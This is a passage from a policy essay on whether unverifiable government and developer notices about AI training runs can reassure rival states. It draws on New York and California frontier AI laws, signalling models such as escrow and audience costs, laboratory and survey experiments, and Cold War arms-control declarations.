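The violations clause of New York's act lets the attorney general sue large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) over either kind of statement the act bans. The law firm Davis Polk reads the act as providing no way to enforce the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but that gap seems to apply only to smaller developers.

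Whether these bans cover a notice to a foreign state depends first on who sends it. They apply to developers, and New York's act limits the word "person" to private individuals and nongovernmental bodies. A false notice from the White House to Beijing would break neither law, nor would one from the Chinese government. But a developer that sent a false notice to a Chinese ministry could be liable, because neither ban is limited to statements made to Americans. New York's earlier version covered only falsehoods in documents the act required, according to the National Law Review, but the final wording has no such limit. A developer that lied to Washington about a catastrophic risk could also be liable, even though Washington could pass the lie on without breaking either law.

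The subject of the notice also matters. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. A false account of a dangerous escape would probably qualify. But a false denial that a company was training a model to help human hackers attack power grids might not, because the hackers would be supervising the model. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which a rival would most like to know about. A statement that a laboratory has found no new training method need not concern catastrophic risk.

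New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer could exempt a secret model by keeping it out of the state. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

Even where the bans apply, the fines are small. If the probability of discovery is 0.2, California's maximum fine of $1 million deters only lies worth less than $200,000, and New York's maximum of $3 million deters only those worth less than $600,000. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million and added the exemption for good faith, according to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly. A public lawsuit could hurt a developer more than the fine if it alarmed customers or investors.

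These laws may raise *q* more than *A*. In California, a developer may not punish employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Davis Polk notes that New York's act has no such protection for employees. But neither law requires anyone to tell the foreign receiver of a false notice, and both keep incident reports out of public records. A California regulator could therefore know that a developer had misled the Chinese government while that government still believed the notice.

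California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government. This could reduce the relay problem, since Washington would depend less on what companies choose to report. Both states will also publish anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 for California and 2028 for New York. If a summary listed ten serious incidents in a year when Washington had sent Beijing one alert, Beijing could reasonably ask about the other nine. The comparison would be rough, because most incidents might not affect China, and an intrusion that injured nobody may not count as critical.

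The laws may not survive in their present form. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

### Whether voters would punish a lie told to an adversary

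Even if the truth came out and everyone believed it, Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Unlike a leader who looks weak after backing down from a threat of war, one who deceives Beijing about a training run may look shrewd. If so, *A* could be close to zero or even negative at home, and raising *q* would not help.

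Voters have more reason to object to a public lie, because the leader has deceived them too. Allies that relied on the same statement would also have a grievance. A private message through the incident channel has no such audience unless somebody leaks it, and its readers would then learn only that their government had misled a rival.

Quek cites research suggesting that authoritarian leaders can face audience costs too. A Chinese leader does not have to win a competitive election, but may still lose standing with the public or within the Party. Because the leadership controls the press, people in China are less likely to hear that a notice was false, so the main obstacle to audience costs in Beijing's case may again be that the lie goes undiscovered.

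Timing weakens audience costs further, because a president who authorised a false notice may leave office before anyone discovers it was false. The penalty then falls on a successor, the party or nobody.

### Penalties large enough to restrain a decisive lead

Patell and Guest address a harder problem than a single false notice. They ask what would persuade a rival that the United States would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten the rival's survival as a state, which they call *trampling*. In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war that would hurt both sides. If there is no war, the United States gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

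Sunk costs provide no reassurance in this model. An aggressive United States has more to gain from avoiding war than a restrained one, so it will bear any cost that a restrained one would. Patell and Guest prove that a cost high enough to make the aggressive type prefer war would make the restrained type prefer war too. Installment costs fail in the same way. Patell and Guest concede only that sunk costs might make voters angrier about a broken promise if the government had spent a lot of money on it.

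Tied hands can reassure a rival even when the pledge doesn't reveal the sender's type. If the penalty for trampling is larger than the gain, even an aggressive United States will hold back. Both types then make the same pledge, so the sceptics are right that the rival can't learn from it which type it faces. But the rival no longer needs to know, and it can feel safer because the pledge changes what the sender will do.

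Regular notices might affect future runs, even though a notice about the past cannot change whether a run took place. A government that had to declare every month whether a certain kind of run was under way, and would suffer serious consequences for a false answer, would have a reason not to start one.

Patell and Guest then explain why ordinary audience costs are unlikely to be large enough. One reason, which they call the *power shift* problem, is that the signal has to restrain a future United States that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. Penalties that look severe now may look trivial by then. A sum equal to 5% of a country's annual income today would equal only 0.5% if income grew tenfold.

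The type shift problem, in which a benign sender later becomes hostile, makes matters worse. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that fears this shift attacks if the chance of it exceeds the cost of war divided by the cost of being trampled. If those costs are 10 and 100, a chance of just over 10% is enough, unless the penalty would still restrain the new leaders.

Audience costs fail for the two statements that matter most, a promise not to use AI to crush a rival and a denial of a training run. Everyone would see the promise broken, but perhaps nobody would be strong enough to punish the country that broke it. Other countries could still punish a false denial, but they might never find out about it.

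### Deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals, because they do not depend on angry voters or on foreign states keeping their influence. Their main example is *escrow*, in which a third party holds valuable assets and returns them only if the sender keeps its commitment. They find three difficulties with it and offer partial answers to each:

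- **When to return the deposit.** An aggressive sender could behave well until it got its assets back. One answer is to keep AI chips indefinitely in a country outside American control, which could seize or destroy them after a violation, while Americans went on using them remotely. Another is to return the deposit a fixed time after the United States reaches some level of AI capability, giving rivals a period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.
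- **How large it should be.** A deposit that voters would accept may be too small to restrain a country with powerful AI. The amount could rise as the economy grew, or the deposit could consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.
- **How to stop the sender taking it back by force.** The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the aggressor would have to strike both at once.

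Escrow could also back an ordinary notice. Suppose the benign sender in the earlier example gains $2 billion from being believed and the hostile one gains $6 billion. Each leaves a deposit for five years and forfeits it if its notice is found to be false. A false notice has a 0.2 probability of being discovered. If tying up the money costs 4% a year, a $15 billion deposit costs $3 billion to hold, and a liar also expects to lose $3 billion through forfeiture. The total of $6 billion is just enough to deter the hostile sender, but the benign sender also refuses because it would pay $3 billion in holding costs to gain $2 billion.

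At a holding cost of 1% a year, a $30 billion deposit would distinguish a benign sender from a hostile one, because the benign sender would pay $1.5 billion while the hostile one would expect to lose $7.5 billion. Patell and Guest's chips, which remain in use, are therefore a more suitable deposit than idle cash. But a deposit does not help anyone discover a lie, and the two sides would need a third party they both trusted to decide whether the notice had been false.

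A related idea is to make the penalty automatic. Under a 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, a complaint of serious non-performance would bring sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine systems that would shut down important American assets after evidence of a first strike. Nobody would then have to be willing to punish a powerful state. But an automatic penalty also gives an adversary a reason to fake the evidence, and the sender would have to be more certain that nobody could fake it if the penalty were heavier.

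They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make trampling impossible. Examples are AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it, or weapons that work only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to confirm both that known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems without them, and they could not do so from a notice they cannot check.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that escrow and automatic penalties are far outside normal policy and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. They present restraint as one option to compare with others, such as preserving a balance of AI power between states.

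### Whether partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest reply that a rival may not need complete reassurance. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage will come or last may also doubt that the United States would use one to trample others. A package of measures, each too weak alone, might then make the rival just confident enough not to attack.

The rival's doubts can greatly affect how informative a notice must be. Suppose the rival would lose 30 from war and 100 from being trampled, so that it attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%. It starts out 80% sure that the United States is hostile. If it is also certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, which a hostile United States would use to trample it, a notice must lower its belief in that hostility from 80% to below 30%. A benign sender must then be more than 9.3 times as likely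 as a hostile one to give the notice. If a benign sender would give it 95% of the time, a hostile one must give it no more than about 10% of the time.

If the rival thinks a decisive advantage is only 50% likely, the notice only has to lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States is hostile to below 60%. A likelihood ratio of 2.7 is enough for that, so the notice would still reassure the rival if hostile senders gave it up to about 36% of the time. The penalties for lying would then have to deter about two-thirds of hostile senders instead of nine-tenths.

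Persuading a rival to slow its own AI programme takes stronger evidence than persuading it not to attack. In the earlier examples, the receiver would slow down only if it was at least 75% confident that the sender was benign. To make this more suspicious rival that confident, the notice would need a likelihood ratio of 12. Penalties large enough to help prevent a war over AI could therefore still be too small to stop both sides racing.

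## Whether people believe such signals: the experiments

The calculations so far have assumed a receiver who works out how often a hostile sender would lie and then revises its belief correctly. Political scientists and economists have tested how people respond by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the models or by asking them to react to an invented crisis. People generally believe cheap talk more than the sceptics' argument implies, and respond to costly signals less than signalling theory implies. Most of the experiments concern threats, and only a few test reassurance directly.

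### Free threats in the laboratory

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) used a game in which cheap talk ought to fail. A "defender" faced eight "entrants" in turn. Each entrant decided whether to challenge, and if challenged, the defender fought or gave way. One defender in three was strong and earned more by fighting. The others were weak and earned 70 by fighting and 160 by giving way, though fighting early might scare off later entrants. Entrants could see how the defender had answered earlier challenges, but not whether the defender was strong or weak.

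Sixteen people played as entrants and sixteen as defenders, at first without messages. Then Tingley and Walter had each defender privately tell every entrant either that it would fight or that it would not. No other player saw the message, so a bluff could not damage the defender's reputation. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every entrant should ignore the threat.

Defenders threatened in 91% of cases, and entrants took the threats seriously. Without messages, 83% of first-round entrants challenged the defender, compared with only 38% after a threat. Yet a threat was almost no evidence that the defender was strong. Even if every strong defender threatened, about 87% of weak ones must have done so too to produce the overall rate of 91%. A threat was therefore at most about 1.16 times as likely to come from a given strong defender as from a given weak one, and should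 have raised the probability of facing a strong defender from 33% to no more than about 37%.

The entrants' caution was partly justified, because making a threat seemed to change what defenders did. The same weak defenders fought in the first round about 16 percentage points more often after making a threat than without one, although with so few players this could be chance. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat showed the entrant that the defender understood the game. They also allow that some defenders may have followed through because they disliked lying or liked to be consistent.

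In the second round, a threat still cut the rate of challenges from 100% to 52% if nobody had yet challenged the defender. From the third round on, threats no longer deterred anyone, because entrants could look at what the defender had actually done.

These results count against the sceptics' prediction that an opponent will ignore cheap talk, but support their worry that a deceiver can exploit credulous receivers. They also suggest that cheap talk matters most between strangers. Although the subject of the notices is new, an intelligence agency in Beijing has decades of evidence about American conduct, so its position is closer to that of the eighth entrant than the first.

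Tingley and Walter's review of earlier experiments supports the view that talk conveys information when interests overlap. Talk helped players coordinate when both wanted to. Majeski and Fricks found that it increased cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, where in theory it should be useless. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher found that talk made little difference to bargaining when interests conflicted. Croson, Boles and Murnighan found that liars gained at first but that their partners later punished them, as one would expect from the argument from reputation. In a companion experiment, reported in *Reputation Building in International Relations* (2011), Tingley and Walter found that players generally try to build reputations when a game repeats.

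### What receivers make of a cost

The models assume that receivers will believe a signal if only a sincere sender would pay its cost. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this for sunk costs. He assigned senders either high or low resolve to fight and let them pay to strengthen a threat. The more resolved senders paid more often, as expected, but receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

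Quek gives more details of these games in his later paper on the four kinds of cost. He set a price that, in theory, only resolved senders would pay, so payment should have settled the receiver's doubts. Free threats, meanwhile, deterred 51% of the people who received one in an internet version of the game and 56% in a laboratory version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A government that spends heavily to support a notice may therefore overestimate how much the expense impresses its rival.

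The later paper compared all four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each respondent read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale on which 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

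| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only if the cost was reducible, meaning that X would get its money back by carrying out the threat. A high cost clearly helped if it was sunk or reducible and helped somewhat with tied hands, but the increase for installment costs could be due to chance. Quek suggests that a small payment may reveal a lack of resolve, and that people naturally expect a sender to recover what it has spent.

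The first column is a reason for caution. The threats in it carried no cost, so they should have been equally credible, but their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap must come largely from wording, and it is almost three times the increase that a high tied-hands cost produced. Ratings for reducible costs started lowest and ended level with those for tied hands, so their advantage may be partly due to how the question described a threat without a cost.

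If the result applies to reassurance too, it favours notices such as a developer's announcement of a harmless run whose cost it expects to recover by selling the finished model. A gesture with no other purpose would have to be very expensive for anyone to give it much weight.

### Audience costs seen by the other side

The prospect of angry voters can make a statement credible only if the rival knows about it. A standard example is President Kennedy's televised announcement of the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, because he could hardly retreat afterwards without embarrassment. But historical critics doubt that this influenced Khrushchev, according to the summary of their findings in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026). In his study of great-power crises, Trachtenberg concluded that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously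 into account. Snyder and Borghard thought he behaved as if he did not understand that Kennedy had made it hard for himself to back down.

Defenders of the theory reply that historians study only crises that happened. If one leader obviously could not back down, the other may have conceded before a crisis began, so the cases in which audience costs worked best would be missing from the record.

Takei and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 American adults to imagine that Country A objected to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Country A's leader did nothing in both versions of the scenario, but in one the leader had first threatened to remove the base by force. The share of respondents who thought that Country A's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was about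 the same whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship.

The experiment therefore supports the idea that a rival can recognise audience costs, even in a country without competitive elections. But it does not refute the historians, because the survey asked respondents directly what Country A's people would think, while a leader in a crisis has to think of that question unprompted. Every respondent also knew that the threat had been empty, whereas a false denial of a training run may never be discovered.

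Evidence on promises of restraint is more mixed. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) cites a survey experiment by Levy and others in which American leaders lost approval by entering a conflict after promising to stay out. A later experiment failed to replicate that result. Both experiments involved a promise that the leader had visibly broken, so they cannot show whether voters would punish a president for secretly deceiving an adversary.

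### Two tests of reassurance

Cebul and colleagues tested whether a good record makes an assurance more believable. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and assured Washington that it looked forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept a similar agreement with Vietnam for five years, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The researchers also varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region.

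China's record of restraint raised the credibility of its assurance by 0.34 points on a five-point scale and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist its demand. The record did not make China's threats less believable. Greater Chinese power reduced the credibility of the assurance by about 0.2 points. If the same holds for AI, the country in the lead would find it even harder to reassure its rivals.

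A good record had a real but small effect. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in respondents' answers and raised the average only from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even when China had kept its word for five years, the average answer was near the middle of the scale. The record also concerned restraint, and Cebul and colleagues point out that a state can have a reputation for restraint without one for honesty. A series of accurate AI notices would build a reputation for honesty, which their experiment did not measure.

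A rival loses more trust than an ally does when it breaks a promise of peace. In 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a large future military build-up by either China or Japan. Learning that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace reduced the share who would believe China's later commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by 5 points, which could be chance. Learning of the broken commitment had no clear effect on respondents' willingness to work with either government on shared problems. This is mildly encouraging for an accident channel, which has to keep working after trust has fallen.

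The second test, in Yoder and Haynes (2020), *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, comes closer to the strategic problem. It paired 321 people, almost all undergraduates, for two rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or defect. Benign players earned most when both cooperated, as in a trust dilemma, while hostile players earned most by defecting while their partner cooperated, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

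The theory they tested holds that benign players can always reassure each other if the first stakes are right. If the stakes are too low, hostile players are tempted to cooperate as a disguise, and if they are too high, benign players defect out of fear. Players' choices shifted as the theory predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, a cooperative move had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5 at the lowest stakes and about 5.7 at the highest. Players' confidence that their partners were benign also rose more after a costlier move.

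But players cooperated much less than predicted. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round only a little over 40% of the time at the best level of stakes. When the initial chance that the other player was benign was two in three, the rate peaked at 54%, compared with a predicted 100%. When that chance was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate between 60% and 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes.

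Many benign players earned less because they were so wary. In one set of conditions, cooperating in the first round would have earned them $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Yoder and Haynes compared players who cooperated when it paid to do so with those who defected. After seeing a partner cooperate, the defectors raised their estimate that the partner was benign by 19 points, while the cooperators raised theirs by 25. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often (65% versus 79%).

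This is probably the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to reassure a rival with a notice the rival cannot check. The partner's cooperation was visible and risky, like a pause that satellites could confirm, and it still left about half of benign pairs in conflict. A notice that only claims a pause gives the receiver less evidence. But the players could not talk, and talking helps people coordinate in other experiments, so a visible act with a notice might have worked better than the act alone.

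### Suspicious people are the hardest to reassure

The average response to a signal can differ from the response of the receivers who matter most. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

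Bayes' rule gives a different pattern. Suppose the more suspicious officials in a ministry put the probability that the sender is benign at 0.40, and the more trusting ones, who already favour slowing down, put it at 0.80. If both groups give a notice a likelihood ratio of 2, their estimates rise to 0.57 and 0.89, and the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 32. But if the suspicious officials dismiss the notice and the trusting ones give it a ratio of 3, the notice reassures only the trusting officials. Their estimate rises to 0.92 while the other group's stays at 0.40, and the gap widens to 52 points.

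People also seem to weigh bad news more heavily than good. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on reactions to troop movements, using a representative American sample. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. A receiver with this bias would believe an announcement of a military AI run but doubt an announcement of a pause.

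This supports the view that reassuring is harder than threatening, but for a different reason from the strategic ones. A receiver may discount good news even if a benign sender has removed every incentive to lie.

### How far volunteers stand in for intelligence agencies

Nearly all the participants were American students or survey volunteers. The main exception is the study of Israeli legislators by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues, who found that costly signals worked on both the legislators and the public. How credible leaders found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. So there is little reason to expect experience alone to remove the biases in the surveys. But the study measured judgements of resolve, and leaders may judge reassurance differently. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers read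 an adversary's reassurances, argues that costs alone cannot explain which signals they believe.

Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that political elites are more patient than the public and better at seeing an opponent's side. Elites should therefore behave more as the models assume, ignoring costless messages between opponents and paying closer attention to costs. Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in skill about as much as their students did, in which case some leaders would still heed a costless threat. Yoder and Haynes accept that more rational policymakers might cooperate more often than their players did, and they are more confident about the direction of their results than about the exact rates of cooperation.

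The stakes were also lower in the experiments. A player in Yoder and Haynes's game won 50 cents for correctly guessing a partner's type. An intelligence agency that wrongly clears a foreign laboratory could expose its country to great danger, and its analysts would expect blame, so agencies are probably slower than volunteers to accept a reassuring notice. Agencies can also wait and look for other evidence, whereas the first entrant in Tingley and Walter's game had only the defender's message to go on.

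The most important difference is that the experiments gave respondents the facts about the sender. Quek's respondents read that Country X had paid a cost, and Cebul and colleagues' respondents read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam. The receiver of an AI notice would first have to find out whether the sender had really paid anything, or whether its earlier notices had been true. The senders in the laboratory games also knew their own type, so none of them passed on a company's mistake in good faith. For both reasons, the experiments probably overstate how much an uncheckable notice would reassure a rival agency.

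None of the experiments described here used a declaration about AI. Patell and Guest draw on the work of Quek and of Cebul and colleagues, but they rely on argument and formal models. A direct test could give officials or analysts the same denial of a training run, but vary how likely a lie was to be discovered and whether the government had inspected the laboratory or only asked the company. It would also need to record what the participants decided to do next, because a receiver can find a notice somewhat more believable and still keep its own programme running at full speed.

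## What unverified declarations between states have been worth

A government may wait decades to learn whether a rival's declaration about its weapons was true, while players in a laboratory game learn within minutes what their partner did. Since the Cold War, states have exchanged such declarations about biological laboratories, nuclear warheads and plutonium. Like a notice about an AI training run, they described work that outsiders could not see, and a rival could usually confirm them only through a spy, a defector or an invited visit.

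### Annual returns on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. In 1986 the parties agreed to send each other annual declarations to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". These now cover laboratories, biological defence programmes, outbreaks of disease, publication of research, laws, past weapons work and vaccine factories. The convention still has no formal verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

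Few states filed at first, but participation has risen every year since 2017. The parties sent 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed that year's return, according to a background document from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025).

Few officials read other countries' returns. In a poll of about 60 participants at a workshop for the officials who handle the returns, only 7% said they regularly looked at those of other countries, and 29% said they never did. The head of the support unit, a small United Nations office that collects the returns, presented these results in August 2025 (*The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Intelligence analysts may read the returns more closely. But states had made about 65% of that year's returns available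 only to other governments, so independent experts who might have noticed a false entry could not see them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, also point to doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis. The head of the unit said the returns were not designed as a tool for judging compliance.

The relay problem affects the returns too. In many countries the official who fills in the forms has no legal power to demand information from laboratories or other ministries, so a return can be wrong even when nobody meant to deceive. According to CBW Events, though, compiling a return helps a government find out what is going on under its own jurisdiction. Regular AI notices might help the US government in the same way, even if China ignored them.

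### The Soviet returns

At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the programme, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Parties to the convention began exchanging declarations in 1987, and the Soviet Union took part. It cannot have disclosed the programme in its declarations, because Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

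Washington was already suspicious of the Soviet Union. An anthrax outbreak had killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which some American scientists found plausible, but the US government concluded that the anthrax came from a weapons facility, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. President Reagan's December 1987 report on Soviet violations of arms control agreements covered the BWC (Reagan Library, 1987). The returns did not remove these suspicions, but the Soviet Union still earned some diplomatic credit. A June 1991 paper in the UNIDIR Newsletter, published by a United Nations research institute, praised both superpowers for their "leading constructive roles" at the conference that created the returns.

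Much stronger evidence came in late October 1989, about two years after the first returns and more than fourteen years after the convention came into force, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end the programme. Leitenberg finds from Soviet leadership papers that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Despite the lie, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons that relied on inspections rather than Gorbachev's word.

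His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin assumed that a decree would be enough, but the officials who had run the programme kept their posts. After more defections, the American and British governments said the work was still going on in September 1992. Russia agreed to let them visit its military laboratories, but talks on arranging the visits failed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014. Foreigners did get into many civilian facilities, because the United States and the European Union were paying to convert them to peaceful work.

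Yeltsin's promise may have been sincere and still false. According to Leitenberg, Soviet officers had also habitually lied to Gorbachev, although Gorbachev knew enough to realize that his own denials were untrue. A rival interpreting a statement from Moscow would have had to guess both how much the speaker knew and whether he was honest.

The Soviet case also suggests that large secrets can last much longer than the earlier calculation about leaks implied. Suppose only 1,000 people understood what the programme was for. If each had had a 1% chance of revealing it before late 1989, it would almost certainly have come out. Even a 50% chance of keeping it secret that long would have required each person's chance of revealing it to be only about 0.07%. At that rate, a secret known to 50 people has about a 3% chance of coming out. A modern American company leaks far more than a Soviet weapons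 laboratory did, but a closed state project might not.

### An honest renunciation and a late admission

Governments can also undermine their own true declarations. The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. But the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American research since 1965. After the announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret weapons programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation had stopped by the middle of the year.

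Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The deception still shows how one agency can undercut another's truthful denial. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, but that did not prove there wasn't one. If an American agency spread false stories about American AI projects to confuse Beijing, Beijing would have the same trouble trusting an honest message from the State Department.

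Until 1987 the Soviet Union had never admitted having chemical weapons. That December it announced a stockpile of about 50,000 tons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, so the earlier figure was at least roughly right. When the Soviet Union announced that figure, it was negotiating a ban that would have exposed a false one, so it had a reason to be fairly accurate. A statement that can't be checked when it is made may therefore deserve more belief if the sender expects inspections later.

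### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw whole categories of tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield) from foreign countries and from its ships. Gorbachev answered within days with similar promises, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The two sides made these parallel pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, without a treaty, and neither could send inspectors.

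Moscow appears to have kept the part of its promise that was easiest to observe. All Soviet nuclear weapons reportedly ended up on Russian soil, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. But Washington alleges that Russia has not destroyed all the warheads it said it would. According to Arms Control Today, the Russian Defence Ministry responded that Russia had fulfilled its obligations, while the Foreign Ministry said on the same day that it had "practically" done so in full. The US State Department (2020) was still assessing the pledges almost thirty years after Bush and Gorbachev made them.

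The difference probably has a lot to do with what outsiders could see. Moving thousands of warheads out of newly independent countries involves trains, guards and those countries' governments. Workers dismantle a warhead inside a closed plant, where a rival cannot easily count the pieces. Nobody has publicly settled whether Russia kept its promise to dismantle warheads.

The withdrawals are still the best historical example supporting the argument from overlapping interests. As the Soviet Union broke up, neither government wanted its warheads scattered among new states with uncertain control over them. Bush also acted before he knew what Gorbachev would do, so his announcement was more than talk. For the same reasons, it is hard to say how much the words alone achieved, since Moscow might have brought the weapons home whatever Washington promised.

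Whatever reassurance the pledges gave did not last. In February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, had just expired. Five months earlier Russia had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea", but he apparently never replied before the treaty ran out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

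### Plutonium reports and what their absence suggested

Plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Under voluntary guidelines published in 1998, nine countries report their civil stocks each year to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which circulates the figures. China declared that it had no separated civil plutonium in 2008 or 2009, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China declared no civilian plutonium in 2008 and 2009* (2011). Unlike the other countries' reports, China's left out the plutonium in used reactor fuel. China declared 13.8 kg for each of 2010, 2011 and 2012, the panel reported in *China's 2012 civilian plutonium declaration* (2013). The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so this stock was very small.

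In October 2017 the IAEA circulated China's plutonium figures for the end of 2016 in *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). China then stopped reporting. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* notes that other countries' reports sometimes arrive up to a year late, so a gap of a few months would have meant little. But by 2021 China had not reported for several years and was building reactors that can produce more plutonium. Al Jazeera reported that nobody outside the project knew whether the reactors were purely for civilian energy or also for weapons.

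The missing plutonium reports made outsiders worry about what China planned to do next, but did not lead them to conclude that the old figures were false. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research funder, explains that a shortage of plutonium had seemed likely to limit the growth of China's nuclear arsenal, and it mentions the missing reports alongside China's growing plutonium work. Analysts publishing with the foundation have used satellite photographs to estimate China's plutonium stock. The tiny quantities in the reports had probably reassured people less than China's willingness to report them.

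States also stop filing for less worrying reasons. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange data on their armed forces every December. The US State Department (2025) lists several that no longer do:

| Country | Last annual data | Explanation or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | For 2003 | The State Department offers training and help |
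| Kyrgyzstan | For 2014 | It is disconnected from the communication network |
| Armenia | For 2020 | Armenia cites its conflict with Azerbaijan |
| Russia | For 2022 | Russia says other states suspended their own commitments towards it |

The State Department says that the missing Russian data make it harder to assess what Russia is doing. But even accurate counts of tanks do not show whether a government plans to use them. Russia sent its last set of data in December 2021, about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. Its behaviour was more revealing in February 2022, when Ukraine formally used the Vienna Document's procedure for explaining worrying military activity and Russia did not take part. A question about a particular AI run may likewise be more useful than a routine declaration, because refusing to answer is harder to excuse as an oversight.

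### Calls that nobody answered

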